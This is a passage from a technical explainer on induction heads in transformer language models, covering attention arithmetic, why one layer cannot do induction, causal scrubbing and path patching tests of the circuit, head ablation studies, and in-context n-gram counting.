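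A difference in attention can produce a much larger difference in the prediction. Suppose full attention to a token would raise its logit by 15, and all 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary otherwise have equal logits. Then B's probability is 98% at $b = 5$ and only 13% at $b = 2$. The latest-match rule gives B 100% in both cases because it has no equivalent of $b$.

Longer texts need higher scores. To put weight $w$ on one match against $n$ other positions at 0, the head needs

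$$b = \ln n + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

For a weight of 0.97, that is 5.1 with five other positions and 10.4 with a thousand.

When A is new, the induction head attends to a default token, which in Elhage and colleagues' models is a special token at the start of the text. If we add such a token to the example with a fixed score of 4, it receives 90% of the attention when no position matches. If a position matches with a score of 8, that position receives 98%.

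When A has several followers, the circuit resembles the count rule but gives different probabilities. In "Anna Berg, Anna Berg, Anna Cole, Anna", a head with a high match score puts two thirds of its attention on "Berg" and one third on "Cole", the same split as the count rule's probabilities. But the head adds to logits. With the same strength of 15, "Berg" gains 10 and "Cole" gains 5, so if their logits started equal, "Berg" becomes about 148 times as likely as "Cole". The count rule would make it only twice as likely. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), a theoretical paper on induction heads, avoids this discrepancy by replacing the final softmax with a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged.

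To follow the latest-match rule, the second head would also have to prefer recent positions. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformers, notes that the induction task has several variants, each needing a slightly different construction.

### Why one layer is not enough

As with "Durs" and "ley", a head in a one-layer model cannot detect that B came right after an A, because the key at position 3 contains no information about the previous token. Adding more heads to the same layer doesn't help directly, because they all read the stream before any of them has written to it.

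Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned this into a theorem. Their task is the latest-match rule, with a blank as the correct output if the current token is new. They consider a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision for each number. If it solves the task on every sequence of length $n$, even with only three different symbols, then

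$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n)$$

This means that the product of the three sizes must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text.

The proof imagines two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a list of $k$ bits, and Bob wants to know one of them, but only Bob knows which. If Alice can send just one message, it must contain at least $k$ bits, since she has to be ready for any choice. Now suppose they have a one-layer transformer that solves the induction task. They write a sequence in which Alice's bits fill every second place. Bob fills the places before them, with "?" before the bit he wants and 0 before the others, and adds a final "?". If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the third, the sequence is

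0 **1** 0 **0** ? **1** 0 **1** ?

The token after the earlier "?" is the bit Bob wants, so the transformer's last output gives him the answer.

Bob can compute that output with little help from Alice. The output of an attention head is a weighted average, which splits into her part and his:

$$Y = \frac{Z_A\, r_A + N_B}{Z_A + Z_B}$$

Here $Z_A$ is the sum of the exponentiated scores at Alice's positions and $r_A$ is the weighted average of the values there. $Z_B$ and $N_B$ are the corresponding sums at the remaining positions, which Bob can compute himself. Alice needs to send only $r_A$ and $Z_A$ for each head, which takes a number of bits proportional to $hmp$. The message must be at least $k$ bits long, so $hmp$ must grow with $k$, and therefore with the sequence length $n = 2k + 1$.

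The split works only with one layer. With two, the stream at Alice's positions would already contain information from Bob's, so she could not compute her part alone.

Two layers need far less. Sanford and colleagues point to constructions in which the number of heads and the dimension stay constant while the precision grows with the logarithm of $n$, provided the vocabulary is no larger than $n$. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no MLPs are enough. In that construction, the first layer needs only positions and the second needs only token content, which fits the roles of the two heads in the circuit. *What One Cannot, Two Can* shows that in models with MLPs, one head per layer is enough even for matching on several tokens.

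The theorem describes how $hmp$ must grow with the length of the text, so it doesn't rule out copying in a one-layer model of realistic size. With GPT-2 Small's 12 heads and 768 dimensions and a precision of 16 bits, $hmp$ is about 147,000, while GPT-2 can take in only 1,024 tokens. In principle, a wide enough single layer could pack the entire text into the vector at the last position, and the output function, which the theorem allows to be arbitrarily complicated, could then do the search. But real models have a fairly simple output stage, so in practice the main obstacle is still the missing information in the keys.

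### Finding the position first

The circuit described so far relies on K-composition, meaning that the first head shapes the second head's keys. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares this circuit with one that relies on Q-composition and works in the opposite order.

In this second design, the first head is a duplicate-token head, which attends from a token to an earlier copy of it. In the sequence C A B D C A, it attends from the last A, at position 6, to the A at position 2, and writes the earlier position into the residual stream at position 6. The second head uses that earlier position, shifted by one, as its query, so it attends to position 3 and copies B.

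| | K-composition | Q-composition |
|---|---|---|
| First head attends | from B to the A before it | from the last A to the earlier A |
| First head writes | the token A, at position 3 | the number of position 2, at position 6 |
| Second head matches | tokens | positions |
| First head can act | as soon as B appears | only when A returns |

The second design works only if the stream contains position information that a head can copy. GPT-2 adds a position embedding to the stream at the start, so it can use either design. Elhage and colleagues used models that add position information only when computing queries and keys, and the rotary method common in newer models also keeps it out of the stream. In such models, a duplicate-token head has no position embedding to copy.

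Another complication with Q-composition is that the current token always matches itself. If both As in our example have a score of 5 and the other four positions have 0, the duplicate-token head puts only 49% of its attention on the earlier A and another 49% on the current one. The attention on the current A does little harm, because it points the next head to position 7, which doesn't exist yet. But it weakens the signal from the earlier A unless the duplicate-token head learns not to attend to the current position.

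Li, Benna and colleagues were interested in this design because it resembles a model of human memory. After recalling a word from a list, people tend to recall words that were near it in the list, more often later ones than earlier ones. In the memory model, recalling a word brings back the context in which it appeared, and that context then brings up the next word. The researchers show that one can rewrite the memory model's equations as a Q-composition head, with context in place of position.

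Both designs follow the copying rule, and the second head can get perfect prefix-matching and copying scores in both. Patching can distinguish them. Replacing the first head's output at position 3 should break the K-composition circuit and leave the other intact, while replacing it at position 6 should do the opposite.

### Fitting 50,000 tokens into 64 dimensions

The copying rule holds for any tokens A and B, but a head in GPT-2 Small represents them with 64-entry vectors, which allow only 64 directions at right angles to one another. The head therefore has to tell 50,000 tokens apart without giving each one a direction at right angles to all the others.

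Right angles are not necessary. If all 50,000 tokens were spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions, each would still match itself best. But its nearest neighbours' scores would be lower by less than one part in 100 million, so the head would need enormous scores to separate the token from its neighbours.

With 64 dimensions the problem is much milder, because random directions are nearly at right angles to each other. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle, is typically within about 0.125 of zero. If the match score is 10 times the cosine and the text contains 1,000 other tokens, the matching position gets 91% of the attention, compared with the 96% it would get if all the directions were exactly at right angles.

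Copying is harder. The match competes only with the other tokens in the text, while the copied token competes with the entire vocabulary. Suppose the head adds 12 to B's logit and adds 12 times the cosine with B to every other token's logit, and that all the logits were equal before:

| | Right angles | 64 dimensions | 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on the match | 96% | 91% | 83% |
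| Probability of the copied token | 76% | 52% | 28% |

Unlike random embeddings, trained embeddings tend to give related tokens similar directions, so some tokens are much harder for a head to separate than others. Several induction heads can compensate by each preserving different information about B. The residual stream is also a constraint, because at B's position it has to hold B, a copy of A, and whatever other components write there.

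If the circuit compresses tokens in this way, its boost should vary from token to token and extend to tokens that resemble B. Both effects appear in a small two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer and 32 dimensions per head. The test sequences contain a random pair AB, with ten random tokens on either side, and end in another A. Here the estimate $\hat\delta$ from the previous section measures the gain in the log odds of B relative to the same tokens in shuffled order. Across the first 10,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the gain was high for almost all of them but varied greatly in size. The copying rule therefore holds widely in this model, but the version with a fixed boost does not.

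The tokens most similar to B also became more likely, with a gain roughly halfway between B's and that of random tokens. This fits a blurred copy of B. But the gain fell steeply from B to its nearest neighbour, then barely fell further by the fifteenth, which blurring alone doesn't obviously explain.

A second problem is that the gain varied about equally with the choice of A and the choice of B. If losing information about B were the main bottleneck, the gain should depend more on B, since a rough copy of A is often enough for a match. A would matter as much as B if the previous-token head wrote A with a minus sign. The induction head would then copy "B minus A", and the A already present at the last position would cancel the "minus A" part. But this requires A to stay almost intact through two rounds of copying, which is hard in 32 dimensions. How the model fits its tokens into so little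 space is still an open question.

### The same circuit in a controlled task

In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) designed a task to study when and why the circuit develops. Memorised continuations don't help, because the "tokens" are random vectors drawn afresh for every sequence. The last vector is correlated with one earlier vector at a random position, and the model has to output a fixed transformation of the vector that came right after that one. The matching vector has the same distribution as all the others, so the model can identify it only by comparing it with the last vector.

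The researchers trained small versions of the GPT-2 and Llama 3 designs, most with two layers of nine heads and sequences of 8 or 16 vectors. A typical run took about a minute on a single graphics card. The loss stayed level, fell sharply and levelled off again. As it fell, the best scores for attending to the previous token and for attending to the token after the match rose from chance to nearly 1. In one run that they examined head by head, both changes happened between steps 120 and 200, and the previous-token heads were in the first layer and the induction heads in the second.

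The result held for models with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers. One-layer models never solved the task, although some of their heads began to move towards one role or the other. This failure supports the claim that the second-layer heads depend on the first-layer ones, which high attention scores alone would not show.

Gonon and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was specific to random vectors. They froze the attention layers of a trained model and retrained only its input and output embeddings on the handwritten-character task that Singh and colleagues had used. The model reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation needed to train one from scratch. The same heads could therefore match and copy a very different kind of input, as one would expect from a copying rule written with variables.

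For a mathematical analysis, they reduced the circuit to its simplest form. They fixed the previous-token head in advance, which amounts to shifting all the keys by one position, and trained only a single matching matrix $W$. With $e$ as the last vector and $W_V$ as the fixed transformation, the model's output is

$$\sum_{t=2}^{T} a_t\, W_V e_t, \qquad a_t = \operatorname{softmax}_t\big(e_{t-1}^\top W e\big)$$

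The score comes from the vector before the source, and the content comes from the source itself.

No finite score puts all the attention on the match, so the model can always reduce its loss a little further by making $W$ larger. This brings the circuit closer to an all-or-nothing match, though it never reaches one. Gonon and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, $W$ grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. Its direction approaches the one that, for a given size of $W$, separates the match most widely from the other positions. In their formula, the smallest gap between the match and any other position grows as about half that logarithm. Raising the gap from 2 to 5, as in the example with C A B D C A, would take roughly 400 times as many steps.

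The proof assumes that training drives the loss to zero and that some interactions between terms vanish. In some experiments, $W$ had not fully reached the predicted direction by the end of training, and the cosine between the two was usually between 0.8 and 0.95. Gonon and colleagues could not tell whether those runs were slow to converge or had converged to a different solution.

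## How much of the copying the circuit accounts for

Finding the two-head circuit in a model doesn't tell us how much of the model's copying depends on it.

The most direct test is causal scrubbing, which leaves the circuit's paths intact and feeds all other paths information from an unrelated text. If the circuit accounts for all of the copying, the model should copy as well as before.

### Feeding the wrong text to the rest of the model

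Researchers ran this test on a model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. They used the attention patterns to identify one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second.

They wanted text on which copying tends to help, so they took web pages and kept only the positions where the current token was on a list. To make the list, they compared two simple predictors for each token A. One used only how often each B follows A in general. The other started from the same frequencies and changed the log odds of B by

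$$\beta\,(m - n)$$

where $m$ is the number of earlier As in the text that B followed, $n$ is the number that something else followed, and $\beta$ is a constant. In "Anna Berg, Anna Berg, Anna Cole, Anna", "Berg" gains $\beta$ and "Cole" loses $\beta$. A token went on the list if the second predictor had the lower average loss by some margin. Since the choice depends only on the current token, the sample also includes places where copying gives the wrong answer.

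The intact model had a loss of 0.160 on these positions. When the two induction heads received an unrelated text and everything else received the right one, the loss rose to 0.213. The difference of 0.053 is the gap that a hypothesis about the induction heads has to close. If $L_H$ is the loss when only the paths named by the hypothesis receive the right text, the loss recovered is

$$\frac{0.213 - L_H}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

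This percentage can fall below 0% if a hypothesis hurts performance more than feeding the heads the wrong text does, or exceed 100% if it happens to improve on the intact model, so it isn't a true fraction.

### The textbook circuit and its refinements

According to the textbook description of the circuit, the induction head's values come only from the source token, its queries only from the current token, and its keys only from the previous-token head.

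To test the claim about queries, the researchers computed the first layer's contribution to the queries from the unrelated text. At the second "Durs", for example, the query would combine the embedding of "Durs" with first-layer outputs from an article about football. If the induction heads ignored those outputs, the loss would stay at 0.160. But this test recovered only 51%.

The test for keys had an extra condition. Only the previous-token head received the right text, and only the token immediately before the source counted. This test recovered 79%, and the test for values recovered 90%. With all three restrictions in place, the textbook circuit recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

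The researchers then relaxed the hypothesis in several steps:

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Typical output of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Four first-layer heads left unrestricted | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Three of them simplified, one restricted again | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
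| 5. Exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, so they add an altered copy of "Durs" to the residual stream. An induction head can learn to read both this copy and the original embedding. The first refinement allowed for this, and recovery rose from 35% to 62%. However, the refinement took the first-layer attention weights from the unrelated text, so they could not carry any information about the text at hand.

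The second refinement let queries and keys depend on the last three tokens, because an induction head may attend more strongly when several tokens in a row match. This added another 14 percentage points.

Three first-layer heads caused a different problem. They attend from a token to all its copies in the text, for instance from the latest "Democratic" to every earlier one, so attention weights borrowed from another text fall on the wrong tokens. The third refinement therefore ran these three heads and the previous-token head on the right text without restriction. It recovered 91%, the highest figure, but it explains almost nothing about what half of the first-layer heads do.

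The fourth refinement is more informative. First-layer heads in this model form their values from token embeddings alone, so a head writes the same thing whether it attends to an earlier "Democratic" or the current one. The researchers treated the three heads as if they always attended to the current token, and the queries still recovered 97%. When they restricted the previous-token head again as well, the total fell to 86%.

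Most of the remaining gap came from the previous-token head, which doesn't always attend to the previous token. For example, where the tokenizer had split the apostrophe in "I've" into two tokens, "ve" attends to "I" rather than the token just before it. The fifth refinement used a short list of quotation marks and common words to sort positions into typical and atypical, and swapped attention weights only between positions of the same kind. This rough correction brought the total to 89%.

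In every row of the table, the figure for all three inputs is within two percentage points of the product of the separate figures. For the textbook circuit, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. The errors seem to compound, and most of the shortfall comes from the queries. The least accurate part of the textbook account was the claim that the current token's embedding alone determines where the head attends.

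### What a recovery of 35% means

One can read the 35% as a sign that the textbook circuit is mostly right but lacks some details. The refinements keep both heads in their roles. An induction head still compares the current token with the tokens before the source and copies what it finds at the source, but it reads the current token through several first-layer heads as well as directly, and it looks at more than one token. Elhage and colleagues had presented the two-head version as the minimal one and noted that more complex ones were possible. The researchers also described the experiment to some members of Olsson and colleagues' team, whose guesses about the result were roughly right.

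On the other reading, the textbook circuit is a small part of what happens in the model. It leaves 65% of the gap unexplained, even though the model has only 16 heads and no MLPs and the text was selected because copying helps there. The refinements that close the gap also make the hypothesis long, and by the fifth it includes all the first-layer heads, three-token windows and a list of punctuation marks.

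We can't read the 35% figure as the share of the copying that the textbook paths do, partly because causal scrubbing puts wrong information into the paths outside the hypothesis. If an induction head reads "Durs" from the embedding and "football" from a first-layer head, it looks for both. The direct path might have done better without the conflicting information. The figure therefore measures how badly false information on the other paths disrupts the heads.

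The percentage also depends on the baseline. In a test on another small model, which judged whether brackets were balanced, one hypothesis recovered more than 70% of the loss but still had a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the sequences in that test were balanced, so a program that always gave a 26% chance of balance would have had a loss of 0.57. The baseline's loss was so high that even a poor hypothesis recovered most of the difference between it and the model's loss.

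Several people who ran such tests came to doubt that they knew how to interpret the results. Variengien scrubbed a larger circuit that he and others had found in GPT-2 Small, which completes sentences like "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". On average, the circuit preserved 22% of the gap between the logits of the two names, with a standard deviation of 64 percentage points. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many more paths matter and nobody knows how to describe them briefly.

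Something similar seems true of induction. The textbook circuit gives the right roles, which later refinements confirm, but it omits many of the connections the model uses. A person who relied on it to predict the effect of editing a first-layer head would often be wrong.

Another way to judge an explanation is by what people can do with it, such as constructing texts on which the model fails. The previous-token head behaves oddly after quotation marks, which suggests such a test. If this behaviour matters, the model should copy less reliably just after an apostrophe like the one in "I've".

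### Counting errors in both directions

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, tested the circuit again with a simpler relative of causal scrubbing, apparently on the same model. Path patching also gives the right text to the paths in the hypothesis and another text to all the rest. The main difference lies in the score, which compares the two losses at each token before averaging:

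$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } |L_H - L_{\text{intact}}|}{\text{average of } |L_{\text{other}} - L_{\text{intact}}|}$$

Here $L_{\text{other}}$ is the loss when both induction heads receive the other text. Because of the absolute values, a hypothesis scores lower whether it makes the loss too high or too low.

One of their texts mentions the "Newport Folk Festival", and when "Newport" next appears, the model predicts "Folk" by induction. The actual next word is "Jazz", so a restricted model that copies less well has a lower loss here, even though it reproduces the intact model's behaviour less faithfully. In a plain average, this accidental improvement would cancel out a failure elsewhere.

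The textbook circuit explained 28.2% on this stricter scale when tested on all tokens instead of a favourable selection. The restrictions on values, keys and queries explained 64.1%, 53.3% and 48.7% when applied separately. The combined figure is low even though Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues made the test more lenient by letting the previous-token head draw on any earlier token.

Adding the outputs of the other first-layer heads at the right positions raised the total to 48.6%, and letting queries and keys use three recent tokens raised it to 55.2%. At that point, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues thought they had included every path that induction should need. But they found that their hypothesis still failed on many names that had already occurred in the text, such as "Bat" in "Batiste".

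They concluded that one of the two induction heads also does something simpler, which they call parroting. The head raises the probability of tokens that have already appeared, whatever the current token is, and favours those that tended to repeat in the training data. For example, it attends to "Brazil" and "UFC" from many different positions. When they added this to the hypothesis, it explained 73.5%.

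Both tests measure how well a hypothesis explains everything the induction heads do, including parroting, which is not induction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also report results for two subsets of tokens, apparently for this one head. From their numbers, the hypothesis without parroting explains 76% on tokens where induction tends to help and 46% on uncommon tokens that repeat an earlier one for any reason. So the circuit, with its added paths, fits induction itself considerably better than the overall figure of 55.2% suggests.

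A high score would still not mean that the hypothesis includes every path that matters. Suppose nine heads always give the same output, and the model's output is whatever the majority gives. Any five heads determine the result, so a hypothesis that includes only five scores 100%, even though the other four do the same thing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore describe their measure as one of sufficiency.

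They also applied path patching to GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL, but for a different behaviour. The prompts had the form "The organization estimates that 40-", with numbers from 0 to 100, and the models tended to continue with a somewhat larger number. For each head, the researchers replaced everything that passed through it with its output for another number and measured how much the prediction changed. In GPT-2 Small, the two most important heads recovered 72.8% and eight of the 144 recovered 98.0%. These figures don't measure copying, because the model can't get the larger number by copying anything in the prompt.

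The GPT-2 experiments are still useful for choosing a replacement. One head in GPT-2 Small seems to detect that the prompt contains a number, regardless of which one. When the researchers corrupted the head's input with random noise, the probability that the model would continue with a number fell from 88.1% to 82.5%. When they instead replaced the head's output with its output from a prompt containing a different number, the probability was 88.0%. Noise destroys the information that the prompts share, including the presence of a number, while a replacement from another prompt changes only the information that differs between them.

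### Statistical tests of an induction circuit

Percentages are hard to interpret, so Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, listed the properties an ideal circuit would have and tested each one statistically. One of their six circuits was an induction circuit from a toy transformer. The score was the log probability of the correct token, such as "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs".

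An ideal circuit should do as well as the full model. Shi and colleagues counted how often the circuit outperformed the model on a random text, and called the two equivalent if

$$\left|\,P(\text{circuit scores higher}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right| < 0.1$$

The induction circuit failed this test, as did the other three circuits that researchers had found in trained models. The only circuits that passed were two that people had written into a model by hand. The test counts wins regardless of size, so a circuit fails whether it is always slightly worse than the model or always much worse. The failure is consistent with the scrubbing results but doesn't show how much of the copying the circuit fails to account for.

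The second property concerns what remains of the model after removing the circuit. If the circuit does all the copying, the remaining model should have no information about the task, and its score on a text should be unrelated to the full model's score on the same text. Of the circuits from trained models, only the induction circuit passed. But passing means that the test found no relationship, and a weak test would often miss one that exists. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their test misses a real relationship.

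The third property is that the circuit has no unnecessary connections. To estimate the effect of an unnecessary connection, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and then removed connections from those paths. They compared each connection in the original circuit with this reference and found no unnecessary ones in the induction circuit. In a GPT-2 Small circuit that compares years, however, they could remove about half the connections without making the circuit match the model less closely.

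Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones, which is a much easier test. The induction circuit matched the full model better than random circuits containing 30% of the model's connections, and removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. They rate it closest to the ideal among the four circuits from trained models.

This favourable result and the 35% are compatible because the hypotheses differ in how much they specify. Shi and colleagues tested a set of connections between heads and let each connection carry whatever information it normally carries. The textbook hypothesis also specifies which token each connection carries information about, and describing that information correctly is harder than finding the right connections.

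### Removing heads and MLPs from larger models

Causal scrubbing requires a precise hypothesis about every path, and nobody has reported such a hypothesis for induction in a large model with MLPs. For these models, the evidence comes mostly from ablating single components.

In the eight small open models in which Saldaña Ulloa measured prefix matching, he also compared the loss of the top induction head with the loss of the whole MLP in the same layer. The following table expresses the damage as a share of the intact model's score on a synthetic copying task:

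| Model | Top head removed | MLP removed |
|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 Small | −0.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| OPT-125M | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| OPT-350M | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Pythia-70M | 12.4% | 18.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.8% | −2.2% |

A negative figure means the model copied slightly better without the component. Removing the MLP reduced copying more in five of the eight models. The exceptions are OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, the same three in which the top head mattered significantly more than random heads. Saldaña Ulloa concludes that induction circuits contribute to copying, but does not claim that attention matters more than the MLPs.

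Pythia-70M shows why the comparison with random heads is necessary. Removing its top head caused the largest relative drop, but removing a random head from this very small model often did comparable damage, so the drop is weak evidence about induction. In Pythia-410M, the effect was statistically significant even though it was less than 1% of the score. The significance levels are also coarse, because with only 24 random heads for comparison, the lowest possible p-value is 0.04.

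The MLP results don't show that MLPs copy. In GPT-2 Small, one MLP has about 24 times as many weights as one attention head, and later layers depend on its output. Setting that output to zero may worsen many kinds of prediction, including copying. A fairer comparison would measure the damage on a task without copying and subtract it from the damage to copying.

Removing one head can have a small effect even if the circuit does much of the copying, because several heads can share each role. The first column measures only the damage that the rest of the model did not compensate for.

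### Which checks a head ablation needs

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) examined how far one can trust such ablations, using GPT-2 Small and a simple copying task. Each prompt was four common words, a full stop, and the first three words again. The correct answer was the fourth word.

The first check concerned the code. In GPT-2, each attention layer joins the results of its 12 heads into one vector of 768 entries and multiplies it by a single output matrix. If $z^{(h)}$ is the result of head $h$ and $W_O^{(h)}$ is that head's part of the matrix, the layer adds

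$$\sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{(h)} z^{(h)}$$

to the residual stream. Removing a head means deleting one term of this sum. Huang found that an existing program instead set 64 entries of the finished sum to zero, which deletes a slice of all 12 heads' contributions. The mistake is easy to make, since both versions zero a block of 64 numbers with the same head's index. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured in the two ways had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

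The second check was whether accuracy was a suitable measure. GPT-2 Small answered 99.5% of the copying prompts correctly, but it typically gave the right word a probability of only about 44%. That probability can fall a long way without changing accuracy, as long as the word stays the model's top choice. On the comparison task, simple addition, the model got every answer wrong, so accuracy could not fall further. Huang therefore used the log probability of the correct answer, which can change in both cases.

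For the third check, she chose the five most important heads on one half of the copying prompts and measured their effect on the other half. This prevents a head from qualifying by luck on a particular set of prompts. Removing one of the five lowered the log probability by 0.412 on average, enough to reduce a typical probability from 44% to about 29%. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of five heads matched the effect of the chosen five.

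So the five heads matter for the copying task. To test whether they matter specifically for copying, Huang subtracted their effect on addition from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139, compared with 0.011 for random heads, with a p-value of 0.078. She had committed in advance to a single larger run with 500 prompts per task, in which the difference shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. The result was clearer in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, where the difference was 0.492 with a p-value of 0.001.

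Huang's experiments show that removing the five heads in GPT-2 Small hurts copying, and that the effect is not due to chance in the sample or to the layers the heads are in. She does not claim that the heads compute induction. The experiments don't rule out that the heads do some general work on which most predictions depend. Setting a head's output to zero also puts the model in a state that did not occur in training, which may cause part of the damage. Huang suggests replacing the output with its average or with the output on another text, but she did not run this check.

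Another reason for caution is that three of the five heads are in the first layer, so they cannot be the induction head of the two-head circuit. They might be previous-token heads that provide input to the induction head, or they might prepare every token for all the later layers. Ablation scores would look the same in both cases. Distinguishing them would require replacing a first-layer head's output only where it enters the keys of a particular later head, as the tests on the two-layer model did.

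## Matching longer contexts and counting what followed

After "Anna Berg, Anna Berg, Anna Cole, Anna", the latest-match rule predicts "Cole" and the count rule predicts "Berg". A model can choose between these two followers by counting them, by comparing more of the text than the single token "Anna", or by favouring recent or early occurrences. Trained transformers do all of these, mostly using extensions of the two-head circuit.

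### Predicting from counts

An n-gram is a run of $n$ tokens. An in-context n-gram prediction takes the last $n-1$ tokens as its context and finds every earlier place in the text where the same context occurred. Each token's probability is the share of those places where it came next. A unigram prediction ($n = 1$) has no context and uses only how often each token has appeared. A bigram prediction ($n = 2$) is the count rule, and a trigram prediction ($n = 3$) depends on the last two tokens. For the text about Anna, the predictions are:

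| Context | Anna | comma | Berg | Cole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unigram) | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| "Anna" (bigram) | 0% | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| ", Anna" (trigram) | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| "Cole, Anna" (4-gram) | no match | no match | no match | no match |

A longer context is more specific but occurs less often. Here only two earlier places match the context for the trigram prediction, and none match the context for the 4-gram prediction.

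A statistical induction head computes the bigram prediction. It is the later head of the two-head circuit when that head gives every match the same high score, as in the earlier example with "Berg" and "Cole". *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) calls the first head's step pair construction. The two tokens at each position can occupy separate parts of the residual stream if the stream is wide compared with the number of distinct tokens, as it is in toy models.

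### From unigrams to bigrams to trigrams

The models in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* learned to count in stages. The researchers trained them on sequences built from two or three distinct symbols. Each sequence came from a new, randomly drawn Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. The models therefore couldn't memorise which pairs were common and had to estimate this from the sequence itself.

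If all chains are equally likely in advance, the best estimate adds one to every count:

$$p(B \mid A) = \frac{c_{AB} + 1}{N_A + K}$$

Here $c_{AB}$ is the number of times B has followed A, $N_A$ is the number of times anything has followed A, and $K$ is the number of symbols. With three symbols, if B has followed A twice and C has followed it once, B gets 50%, C gets 33% and A gets 17%.

The two-layer attention-only models ended up close to this optimum. The researchers compared the models' outputs with each strategy throughout training. The predictions were uniform at first, then resembled unigram counts for a long time, then changed quickly to bigram counts. One-layer models never made the change to bigram counts. By the end of training, the two-layer models' attention patterns matched the two-head circuit.

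As we saw with "Berg" and "Cole", a head that adds frequencies to logits can greatly exaggerate a two-to-one difference. With so few symbols, the exaggeration matters little because a suitable linear rescaling of the output brings the loss close to the optimum.

The unigram stage seems to have delayed the better solution. When the researchers changed the training data so that single-symbol frequencies were uninformative, the models learned the bigram solution much faster, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. A simplified version of the model suggests why. At the first training step, the second layer already starts to match each symbol with itself, but the first layer gets no useful signal about where to attend. It mostly learns to favour the current position, which leads to unigram counting. The first layer learns to attend one place back only after the second layer has begun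 to match.

The models mentioned earlier that went on to triples had three heads per layer, and their training sequences made the next symbol depend on the last two. Models with one head per layer got no further than bigrams. (The proof that one head per layer is enough for longer matches relies on MLPs, which these models lacked.)

### Heads that match two tokens

To match on two tokens, the later head needs keys that contain the two tokens before each position. *In-Context Language Learning* identified an arrangement of heads that can supply these keys. In the earlier causal scrubbing tests, letting queries and keys depend on the last three tokens improved the explanation of a small model's induction heads.

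The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer on strings from random artificial languages. A small machine with 4 to 12 internal states generated each language, and each state allowed between one and four next symbols. Each text contained 10 to 20 strings from the same language, and the model had to infer from them which symbols could come next.

In the text A B C … A B, the head in layer 2 attends to the previous token, so it writes A at the position of B and B at the position of C. The head in layer 3 also attends to the previous position, so at C it can pick up the A that layer 2 wrote at B's position. C's position now contains information about both preceding tokens. The head in layer 5 compares them with the last two tokens of the text and attends to C.

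The layer-5 head is an in-context n-gram head. Ideally, if the current position is $i$, such a head divides its attention equally among all earlier positions $j$ that satisfy

$$x_{j-r} = x_{i-r+1} \quad \text{for } r = 1, \dots, k$$

where $k$ is the number of tokens that have to match. Here $k = 2$, and an ordinary induction head has $k = 1$.

This attention pattern would let a model make trigram predictions, but it doesn't prove that the model does. The researchers therefore compared the outputs of a larger, 12-layer transformer with those of simpler predictors, using the total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common.

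| Comparison | Distance from the 12-layer transformer |
|---|---|
| Small network that combines n-gram frequencies | 0.16 |
| Trigram counts, with shorter contexts as a fallback | 0.21 |
| Algorithm that tries to reconstruct the machine | 0.31 |
| True probabilities | 0.36 |

The large transformer's predictions were closer to trigram counts than to the true probabilities of the language. A two-layer transformer was closer to bigram counts (0.20) than to trigram counts (0.25), as we would expect if it had too few layers to collect two previous tokens. A small network that received only the unigram, bigram and trigram frequencies and learned to combine them matched the large transformer best. This suggests that the large transformer also mixes contexts of different lengths.

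The researchers also trained probes, small networks that estimate a given quantity from a model's internal vectors. The probes estimated bigram and trigram frequencies more accurately from transformers than from models of other designs. But a probe can find information that the model never uses, and different mechanisms can produce similar outputs. So the evidence that the layer-5 head produces these predictions is suggestive, and removing that head would be a more direct test.

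### A circuit that weighs partial matches

The heads described so far treat a match as all or nothing. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* gives a construction in which one head weighs full and partial matches together. The construction uses a simplified two-layer transformer without MLPs. Each head writes its output to a separate section of the stream, and the model reads its probabilities directly from the last head's output.

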